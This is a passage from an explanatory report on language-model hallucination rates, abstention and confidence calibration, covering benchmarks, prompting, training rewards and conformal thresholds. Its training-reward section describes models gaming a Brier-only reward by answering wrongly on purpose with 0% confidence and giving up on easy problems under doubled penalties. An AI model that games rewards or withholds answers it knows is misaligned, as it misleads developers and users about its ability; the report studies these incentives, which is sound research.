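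Even so, 46% is too low for selective trust. A reader who loses as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one would do better to ignore both models. A model can abstain on half the questions and still get most of its answers wrong. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, though, so this result doesn't show how often gpt-5-thinking-mini is right on everyday questions.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

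The company Artificial Analysis runs a larger test of this kind and publishes the results for most leading models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, as 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The original had 6,000. The company removed 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. When it launched the revision in October 2026, the company found that 86 models' scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so the two sets seem equally hard.

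Another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

The test also yields a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

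hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The correct answers do not appear in this formula. The rate is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers, so it measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of answers that are wrong. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h, the share of all questions answered wrongly is h × (1 − a), so

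error rate when answering = h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a))

The hallucination rate can be lower or higher than the share of answers that are wrong. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have a hallucination rate of 26 / 78 = 33%, but 54% of its answers are wrong. On AA-Omniscience, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of 70%, but only about 24% of its answers are wrong, because it gets so many questions right.

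The table converts the figures for three models as of November 2026. The last two columns show how many points per 100 questions a reader would score by accepting every answer, first if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and then if it loses three times as many.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Reliability when answering | Points at cost 1 | Points at cost 3 |
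|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 96% | 46 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 70.0% | 22.1% | 76% | 46 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.2% | 94.1% | 51.6% | 47% | −6 | −110 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but a reader who cares more about errors has strong reason to prefer Argon. DeepSeek V4 Pro gets nearly as many questions right as Argon answers, but nothing in its behaviour distinguishes its correct answers from its mistakes.

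The table's decimals, Argon's accuracy and both of DeepSeek's figures come from an aggregator of benchmark results. Artificial Analysis publishes rounded figures of 4% for Argon's hallucination rate and 68% for Fable 5.1's accuracy. It also gives Fable 5.1 a net score of 46, which matches 68.4 − 22.1. Argon's score would also be 46, which is consistent with its absence from the company's top three (54, 48 and 46).

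Partial answers add some uncertainty because the conversion treats them as if the model had declined, but a reader may well believe a partial answer. Argon declined or partly answered 49.5% of the questions. If partial answers made up 5 of those 49.5 percentage points and a reader counted them as failures, Argon's reliability when answering would fall from 96% to 87%. The four grades also don't separate policy refusals from abstentions.

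The hallucination rate can also give a developer who wants a higher index score a small reason to make a model withhold an answer it knows. In the company's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy counts for 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. For a model in Argon's position, these weights make a guess worthwhile only if it has about a 50% chance of being right, which is the kind of incentive Kalai and colleagues ask for. But Fable 5.1 gave about 664 wrong answers among 948 non-correct responses. If it answered one more question correctly, the same 664 errors would be divided by 947, and its hallucination rate would rise slightly. That rise would lower its index score by slightly more than the extra right answer raised it.

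### Does Argon show that high selectivity is possible?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be unable to separate their errors from their knowledge much better than they do now, when AUROC values are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Argon's result is relevant to this conjecture, but a proper test requires knowing how many questions Argon would get right if it had to answer all of them, which Artificial Analysis doesn't report.

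If Argon would get 50% right by answering every question, it currently withholds almost none of its right answers, and its choice of what to answer is close to perfect. If it would get 70% right, it withholds nearly a third of its right answers to reach 96% reliability. The next table covers several possibilities, assuming that Argon's existing answers would stay the same. The fourth column treats answering or declining as the only signal. The last column estimates the AUROC of the confidence behind that choice, assuming that the scores for right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

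| Accuracy if forced to answer | Right answers withheld, per 100 questions | Share of right answers lost | AUROC of answering or declining | Estimated AUROC of underlying confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 12 | 20% | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 22 | 31% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 32 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.85 |

On these assumptions, Argon's confidence would fall within the usual range only if Argon could get about 80% of the questions right. That seems unlikely, since the highest accuracy of any model on the test is 68%, achieved by Fable 5.1, which attempts at least 90% of the questions. Argon is therefore good evidence that a model can do better than 0.85 on questions of this kind. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, the loss of right answers became negligible at 0.95. Whether Argon reaches that level depends on its forced accuracy and on the shape of the curves.

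A tester could settle most of this by running the same questions with an instruction to guess. The wording Kalai and colleagues suggest for their zero threshold would suit this, since it tells the model to make its best guess even if it is unsure. The test would not show how Argon decides when to decline. Google may have trained it to recognise gaps in its knowledge or just to be very cautious about obscure subjects, and the two could produce similar scores here but different behaviour elsewhere.

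### Does internal confidence drive abstention?

A model could decline because it is unsure of the answer, or because the question resembles ones it was trained to decline. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tries to distinguish these causes in four phases. The researchers converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options, and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. All four models are older than Argon, and none reasoned before answering.

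In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice, recalibrated these probabilities using 1,000 other questions, and separately asked the model how sure it was. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the third phase, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B to make it more or less confident. In the fourth, they told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated level.

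A model's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it abstained in the second far better than anything else the researchers measured, including the question's difficulty, wording and topic, and how easily a Wikipedia search found related text. For GPT-4o, each 10-point rise in confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. A fixed tendency to decline certain kinds of question would not explain this pattern.

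The recalibrated probabilities had calibration errors of 0.03 to 0.11 across the models, compared with 0.16 to 0.27 for the models' verbalized confidence. This comparison favours the probabilities because the researchers corrected them against known answers but did not correct the verbalized confidence.

In the third phase, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, then subtracted the average for 25 where it favoured an answer only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference did not simply reflect whether its answers were right. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, as it handled 500 new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

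This is strong evidence that researchers can control abstention from inside the model, but weaker evidence that the model's confidence in its answer controls abstention. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. An adjustment built from that gap should change the abstention rate even if it carried little information about whether the answer was right. The same objection applies to their estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect, because their measure of those shifts also includes the probability of abstaining.

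### Abstaining on the wrong questions

Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low may not make its answers much more reliable. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of about 5 points.

Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o answered 637 right and 363 wrong in the first phase, and 300 right and 134 wrong in the second. If its underlying choices stayed the same, it withheld 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones. About 60% of the withheld answers would therefore have been right, close to the 64% it got right in the first phase. A reader who assumed GPT-4o didn't know the answer whenever it abstained would have been wrong more often than not.

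Gemma 3 27B shows a similarly small gain in accuracy. It was right 55.1% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, the paper reports 41.6% right, 31.2% wrong and 27.2% declined, so 57% of the answers it gave were right. The paper's text gives 60.5%, which would be correct if the wrong and declined shares were swapped. Even when the steering experiment made the model abstain on two thirds of the questions, only 59.2% of its remaining answers were right.

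These results are hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.90 that the paper reports for GPT-4o's recalibrated confidence. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a model with that AUROC could have answered the 43% of questions it was most confident about and been right on about 94% of them. For Gemma 3 27B, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.81 in one place and 0.62 in another. If GPT-4o's true value were also about 0.62, even answering strictly by confidence would have raised its accuracy on the questions it answered to only about 73%, close to what the experiment found.

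The instructions may also have led GPT-4o to decline some questions because of doubt about the options rather than about its own knowledge. They said that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct option. GPT-4o's abstentions might match its errors more closely with a neutral prompt, but ordinary users' questions can also contain misleading hints.

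### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The fourth phase is close to a test of the stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. The researchers told each model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. At higher thresholds, the models abstained more often and their answers were slightly more accurate, but they did not apply the thresholds as stated. When GPT-4o's recalibrated confidence was 80%, it should have answered at every threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised the accuracy of its answers by only about 1 point.

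The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time at every threshold below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. They used the paraphrase that produced the most abstention. A user who types "only answer if you're at least 90% sure" can't know in advance how often her wording will make the model abstain.

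*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on open models given stated scoring rules, draws the same distinction in its title. A model that says "I don't know" more often after reading about a penalty may not be declining the answers whose chance of being right is below the threshold. This doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues' case for stating penalties, because they leave open whether existing models can follow such instructions and mainly want to change what developers aim for.

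### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask questions with known answers, so a model abstains on them only because it lacks the answer or doubts it. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer as worded. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects such questions from 20 datasets. Some have unknown answers, missing details or false premises, and others call for up-to-date information.

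In one study, 20 models often answered questions when they should have abstained, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where that training concentrates. One plausible explanation is that developers usually train reasoning on problems with checkable answers. A model that has only seen solvable problems learns to treat every problem as solvable, so when a maths problem leaves out a necessary number, it may make one up.

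Later models show that reasoning doesn't have to lead to guessing. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini declined 1%, though both reason before they answer. The difference must come from something else about how OpenAI trained them. This fits the incentive argument, but it does not show that scoring was the cause.

Success on obscure facts may not carry over to unanswerable questions, because checking an answer for gaps in knowledge is different from checking a question for a false premise. The five open models that Sadi and colleagues tested in 2026 asked for clarification or declined on only about a third of the questions that lacked their main subject. Argon's 96% comes entirely from questions with correct answers, so it is little evidence of whether Argon would notice that a user had asked for the date of an event that never happened.

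### The cost of abstaining too often

Developers can make almost any model abstain more by telling it to. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on 50 questions, some of which the model should decline. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was inadequate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined every question they should have, but they also declined 10% of the answerable ones. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still answered some questions with conflicting evidence. The 10% figure is imprecise because it represents at most five questions.

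The same paper's second test has 100 questions without supporting evidence and counts abstention as the correct response to all of them, so a program that always abstained would get a perfect score. A test of abstention therefore also needs enough answerable questions to measure how many correct answers the model loses by abstaining, and it should score the two kinds of question separately.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer harms the reader. GPT-4o's abstentions in the multiple-choice experiment would help very few people. If the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 times the benefit of a right one, the reader does better when the model answers everything. If it is more than about 2.2 times the benefit, she does better to ignore the model, because even when it can abstain, its answers are wrong too often.

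The choice is more attractive among the most selective models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong, so about 93% of the answers it gives are correct. Compared with Argon, it gives roughly 10 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Argon is the better choice only for a reader to whom a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

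## Can training, prompting or statistical methods make confidence more dependable?

Developers can make a model's stated confidence much better calibrated, and they can cap how often it gives a wrong answer. They have had less success improving discrimination, which determines how many right answers a reader must give up to avoid the wrong ones. The easiest method is to change the prompt, which requires no training or access to the model's internals.

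### Stating a reward for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also offer the model points for abstaining. Their prompt asks for a confidence figure with each answer and says that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. It also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt, and the model is not trained on them. A model that maximised its expected points would answer whenever it was more than 70% sure, because its expected score for answering, p − (1 − p), is above 0.4 when p, its probability of being right, is above 0.7.

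In the test, the model first answers or abstains. If it abstains, the researchers ask for its best guess. These guesses show how many right answers the model withheld. Gemini 4 Argon's results don't include this information.

The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions from PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts. In the last row, the tester ranks the answers by stated confidence and accepts the top ones until coverage matches I-CALM's. The points are a reader's score if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, or three times as many.

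| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate when answering | Points at cost 1 | Points at cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97 | 45 | 52 | 53% | −6 | −110 |
| Permission to answer "I don't know" | 29 | 23 | 6 | 22% | 16 | 3 |
| I-CALM | 56 | 36 | 20 | 36% | 16 | −24 |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 56 | 38 | 18 | 32% | 20 | −16 |

I-CALM removed 32 of the 52 wrong answers, along with about 9 right ones. About a fifth of the answers the model withheld would have been right, compared with about 60% of those GPT-4o withheld in the multiple-choice experiment. The model's knowledge did not change, since it got about 45% of the questions right with I-CALM and 46% with the ordinary prompt when forced guesses were counted.

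For GPT-5 mini, the cutoff on stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage, so the payoffs and principles added nothing to the information already in the confidence figures. I-CALM did better on the other two models in the main comparison. With I-CALM, 32.2% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers were wrong, compared with 33.0% with the cutoff. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 51.5% and 57.1%. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM targets abstentions 28.7% better on average, measured by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right ones withheld. That average combines a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, the oldest and least accurate of the three.

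GPT-5 mini also did not use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. If it had followed the 70% threshold and judged its chances correctly, well over 70% of its answers would have been right, but only 64% were. The researchers then tried extreme payoffs, starting from about the same error rate as I-CALM without its five principles. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have stopped the model from answering unless it was more than 99% sure, but the error rate when answering stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points lowered the error rate to 28.5%, but the published rates imply that the model still answered about 43% of the questions, even though abstaining earned 40 times as many points as a correct answer.

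A cautious reader would do better with a prompt that simply permits the model to answer "I don't know" than with I-CALM. Zong and colleagues think this prompt makes the model answer too few questions, but when an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, it is the only method in the table that leaves the reader better off than ignoring the model. However, the same permission made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of the questions, so a prompt that works with one model needs to be tested again on another.

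### Rewarding honest confidence during training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that replies that earn a high reward become more likely. Developers usually train reasoning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

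reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward for a wrong answer = −q²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence q equals p, the true probability of being right, so the model scores highest on average by stating that probability. When p is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average and stating 100% scores 0.20. The p² term rises with p, so the model also scores higher on average by giving the answer most likely to be right.

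The reward also favours discrimination. If a model can divide its answers into a half that is right 90% of the time and a half that is right 30% of the time, and states those confidences, its average reward is (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45. A model with the same overall accuracy that can only state 60% every time averages 0.36. But the proof doesn't show that a model has the information to divide its answers. If it can't tell its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, the best it can do is state its overall accuracy every time.

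Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions so the model would sometimes lack the evidence. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

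| Confidence signal | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities, after ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier, after ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
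| Stated, after Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. At 63% accuracy, its calibration error was 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same values that result from stating about 100% confidence in every answer. The Brier reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself, since prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty still left a calibration error of 0.34.

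The improvement in discrimination is less impressive. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's token probabilities already ranked its answers slightly better than the new model's stated confidence did, so the training mainly turned information the model already had into usable figures. On the other datasets, the new model's stated confidence ranked answers best, but its AUROC of 0.68 is at the low end of what other methods achieve on factual questions, and its calibration error of 0.21 is high. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question in these datasets, the stated confidence for mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

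If the reward during training is only the Brier penalty, with no point for being right, a model could earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four of their question sets.

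Doubling the penalty while keeping the point for a right answer causes a subtler problem. An honest reply then earns p × (2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model earns more by giving up on its harder questions with a reply such as "Unknown" and 0% confidence. On a version of HotpotQA with missing passages, its accuracy on hard questions was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% under the ordinary reward. On a set of mathematics problems, it went beyond sensible abstention and gave up on almost everything, including easy problems that it solved 53% of the time under the ordinary reward. With the single penalty that Damani and colleagues used, accuracy stayed close to normal.

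Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the test that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which the penalty for a wrong answer depends on a stated threshold t. They prove that averaging the test's scores over many thresholds produces a reward under which a model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose. With equal weight on every threshold, this reward has the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score. Damani and colleagues' reward corresponds to weights of 2 × (1 − t), which put 1% of the total weight on thresholds above 90%, compared with 10% under equal weighting. A developer who wants readers to rely on a model's most confident answers may prefer more weight on high thresholds. But in one of the four experiments, equal weighting reduced accuracy on easy mathematics problems from 53% to 33%.

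*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward but also uses confidence figures that the model states during its reasoning.

### Recalibrating on held-out answers

A developer can also correct a model's confidence figures without changing the model. She collects questions that were not used in training and have known answers, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on them, and fits a rule that converts confidence into expected accuracy. She then applies the rule to the model's confidence on new questions.

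Temperature scaling is the simplest such rule. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, which the developer chooses to best fit the held-out answers. If T is 2, this is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A confidence of 99% becomes 91%, and 60% becomes 55%.

Temperature scaling moves every confidence figure towards or away from 50% but never across it, so it couldn't repair a source whose "95%" answers are right 24% of the time. Isotonic regression could, because it sorts held-out answers by confidence and replaces each level with the share that were right. If a higher level is less accurate than the one below it, the method merges the two. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of answers at 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, and they are right 50%, 65% and 60% of the time. The new figures are 50%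 for the first level and 62.5% for the other two. Isotonic regression needs more data than temperature scaling, since a level with only a few held-out answers gives an unreliable share.

Recalibration can remove very large calibration errors, as it did for Wu and colleagues on SimpleQA, but it can't improve discrimination if it keeps the answers in the same order, because discrimination depends only on that order. The most confident fifth still contains the same answers and the same errors, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly by merging confidence levels, but it can't separate two answers that started with the same confidence.

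A correction can change how answers rank by confidence only if it uses information besides the original figure, such as the subject of the question. The classifier in Damani and colleagues' comparison used the problem and the model's full solution. It raised the AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.66, but reached only 0.58 on the other datasets.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods set a confidence threshold that comes with a limit on errors. They don't require the confidence figures to be calibrated. To keep the chance of releasing a wrong answer at or below a limit α, a developer can proceed as follows:

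1. Collect n questions with known answers, of the kind users will ask, and record the model's answers and confidence.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers at or above it. Call this number W.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (W + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than α.
4. On new questions, release an answer only if its confidence reaches that threshold.

With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The formula adds 1 in case the answer to the new question is also wrong and released, which would make 50 in 1,000.

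The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the questions, including the new one, were equally likely to appear in any order. Random draws from one pool of questions meet this condition, but a new kind of question may not. The guarantee is also an average over possible samples and questions, so it doesn't promise a 5% chance of error for each question.

A reader can easily mistake this limit for a different one. It bounds the share of all questions that end in a released wrong answer, including the questions on which the model abstains. She is more likely to want a bound on the share of released answers that are wrong. The two are related by

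share of all questions answered wrongly = coverage × error rate when answering

If a model answers 20% of questions, capping wrong answers at 5% of all questions allows an error rate of 25% among the answers a user sees. A model that answered 5% of questions and got every one wrong would also comply. In *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025) describe their limit as, for example, 5% error among answered cases, but their conformal rule counts released errors as a share of all questions.

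Bounding the error rate among released answers is harder, because raising the threshold doesn't always lower that rate. A stricter threshold may remove more right answers than wrong ones. The developer can instead test each threshold as a statistical hypothesis. She assumes that more than 5% of the answers it releases are wrong, and accepts the threshold only if the results on her sample would be very unlikely under that assumption. This applies a method called Learn-Then-Test.

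She needs substantial evidence. Suppose she fixes one threshold in advance and wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is no more than 5%. If she finds no wrong answers, she needs at least 59 released answers. If she has 200, no more than 4 (2%) may be wrong. If she tries several thresholds, one is more likely to look good by chance, so she needs stronger evidence. With ten thresholds and a simple correction, she needs 104 answers with no errors instead of 59. Zong and colleagues provide a rule of this kind for the confidence figures that I-CALM collects.

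Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 that this stronger guarantee can be practical. Their program labelled almost 60% of a standard set of photographs and abstained on the rest. They guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of no more than 2% on the photographs it labelled. They counted a label as right if the true category was among the program's five best guesses.

However, a guarantee doesn't improve the confidence signal. A conformal method applied to the simulated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 could hold the error rate among released answers to 5%, but it would release almost no answers.

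### Hedging in line with the model's own uncertainty

A confidence threshold withholds every answer that scores below it, including the correct ones. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give these answers with faithful hedges, which match its internal confidence. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not certain" that it might well give a conflicting one.

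Suppose a model has 60% internal confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it abstains on all of them, the reader avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. If it hedges instead, she gets all 100 answers with a warning that many are wrong. Yona and colleagues compare hedging to a doctor distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis she is still testing. They argue that a model can in principle hedge faithfully because its words only have to reflect its internal state, whereas eliminating errors would require everything it says to be true.

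Liu and colleagues try to achieve this by prompting, with a method called MetaFaith. A developer gives one language model a master prompt about human metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking. That model writes instructions for another model to reflect on its confidence and express it in its answers. The developer then places these instructions before each user's question. The largest gain in faithfulness that Liu and colleagues report is 61%, from a low base, and human judges preferred the resulting replies in 83% of comparisons.

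Methods designed to make confidence match accuracy don't necessarily make it faithful. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods on four models and four sets of questions. Temperature scaling raised faithfulness in some cases and lowered it in others. The second method prompted the model to list facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, and the third gave more weight to the words that matter most to an answer's meaning. Both reduced faithfulness scores, from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29.

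The main objection to faithful hedging is that it leaves confident errors unmarked. A faithful model that has learned a popular myth will state it without a hedge, and such errors do the most harm to a reader who believes only unhedged answers. Yona and colleagues accept this and call them "honest mistakes". They reply that only teaching the model more facts can remove these mistakes, so developers should pursue both faithful hedging and factual accuracy.

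The reply is reasonable as a research plan, but it limits how much faithful hedging can help readers decide which answers to trust. A hedge that reflects a model's internal confidence can't be a better guide to accuracy than that confidence is. Disagreement among repeated answers has separated right answers from wrong ones much better than unprompted hedges have, although the two were tested on different models and questions. Better hedging could therefore give readers a much more useful signal than they have now, but it still wouldn't flag errors that the internal signal misses.

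Teaching a model to hedge faithfully is also difficult. Yona and colleagues point out that training examples are fixed, while the model's knowledge keeps changing. If an example expresses doubt about a fact the model has since learned, it will teach the model to hedge when it shouldn't. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure, and appear faithful without using its internal confidence.

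### Making a claim vaguer until it is safe

A model can also give a less specific answer when it is uncertain. If it is uncertain whether the largest city in the United States is Los Angeles or New York, it can answer "a coastal city", which is true of both. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats a vague claim as a set of possible answers. On this view, "I don't know" is the vaguest claim because it leaves every answer open.

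The method first samples 100 answers to a question and groups them by meaning. The largest group is the starting answer. A language model then adds other groups in order of their similarity to it. For example, if the starting answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, the model adds 2019 before 2016. For each enlarged set, a language model writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest. The researchers use held-out questions and Learn-Then-Test to decide what share of the 100 answers a claim must cover to keep errors below a chosen limit.

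One question was where Pepi Litman was born. The model first answered Kiev, which was wrong. Its first revision, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong, but the next revision, without "central or eastern", was right.

This approach avoids the confusion between the two kinds of guarantee because the model gives some answer to every question, so the error rate among its answers is the same as the error rate over all questions. In tests on SimpleQA and on real queries from Google users, the observed error rates stayed within the guaranteed limits. On SimpleQA, the method also gave considerably more accurate answers than abstention when both backed away equally far from the original answers. By being less specific, Llama 3 8B scored above GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of these questions right.

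The comparison with GPT-4o makes the smaller model look better than it is, because the graders accepted any relevant claim that was consistent with the correct answer. They would accept "a coastal city" for "New York", even though it says much less. Jiang and colleagues found that the claims became steadily less informative as they became more accurate. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. "Ukraine" may be enough for someone placing a singer's career in its regional setting, but not for someone filling in a birthplace on a form.

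The rewritten claims also don't always match the answers they are meant to cover. In a check of about 50 claims, one of the researchers listed the answers that each claim allowed. The claims should have excluded about 19% of those answers, and they left out about 9% of the answers they should have covered. The limit on errors accounts for such faults because it is set using the held-out test, but a reader could still misjudge which answers a claim was meant to cover. She may also not realise that a vague claim expresses doubt, since "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" contains no hedge.

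Sampling 100 answers and rewriting them takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 3,770 of the rewritten examples to produce the rewrites in one step. When they asked it to make claims from biographies safer, it matched the requested level of confidence better than the same model without this training.

Making answers vaguer doesn't fix confident errors either. If all 100 sampled answers repeat the same myth, they form a single group that covers every answer, so even the strictest setting leaves the claim unchanged. If such errors made up 15% of a model's answers, no setting could guarantee an error rate below 15%.

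## How can a user check that confident answers are reliable, and when does the result stop holding?

A user can test a model's confident answers with a few hundred of her own questions and no access to the model's internals. The result applies to similar questions put to the same model in the same way. It may stop holding if she changes the subject, asks for longer answers or argues with the model, or if the developer updates it.

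### Testing a confidence threshold

Suppose a librarian wants to know when she can pass on a chatbot's answers without looking them up. She could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of questions that readers have brought to her desk.
2. Put each question to the model in a new conversation, ask for a confidence percentage in the same words every time, and record the answer and the percentage.
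3. Have a colleague grade the answers against reliable sources without seeing the percentages.
4. Split the questions at random into two parts. In the first part, find the lowest confidence threshold above which nearly all the answers are right.
5. Apply that threshold to the second part and count the wrong answers above it.

The error rate in the first part is probably too low, because she chose the threshold that made it look good. She didn't use the second part to choose the threshold, so the error rate there is a fair estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* likewise recalibrated the model's confidence on 500 trivia questions and tested the result on 2,000 others, leaving out any used earlier in the study.

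Strict matching can make a good source look bad by marking correct answers as wrong. The same researchers first graded the replies with a computer, which accepted an answer only if it matched a listed one. They then reviewed 150 of the replies, including 62 that the computer had marked as errors, and judged 40 of those 62 to be right. They chose the replies to cover different cases, so this doesn't show how often the computer was wrong overall.

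A language model can grade more flexibly, but the tester should first compare its marks with a person's. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose the grading model for the Artificial Analysis test this way in *AA-Omniscience*. A grading model may share a misconception with the model it is grading and mark the error as correct, so it needs a reliable answer key.

### How many confident answers are enough?

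If a source's confident answers are wrong 5% of the time, the chance of 59 right answers in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A librarian who finds no errors in 59 confident answers can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. This 95% describes her test, not the percentages the model outputs. To claim an error rate below 1%, she needs 299 answers without an error.

Only answers above the threshold count. If 30% of answers are above it, a user needs about 200 questions to get 59 confident answers and about 1,000 to get 299, all in the second part of the sample.

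Even one or two errors make a large difference:

| Wrong answers found | Upper limit on the error rate, from 59 answers | Answers needed to claim below 5% | Answers needed to claim below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | just under 5% | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 10.3% | 124 | 628 |

The imaginary model's "certain" answers were right 48 times out of 50, an observed error rate of 4%, but the true error rate could be as high as 12%.

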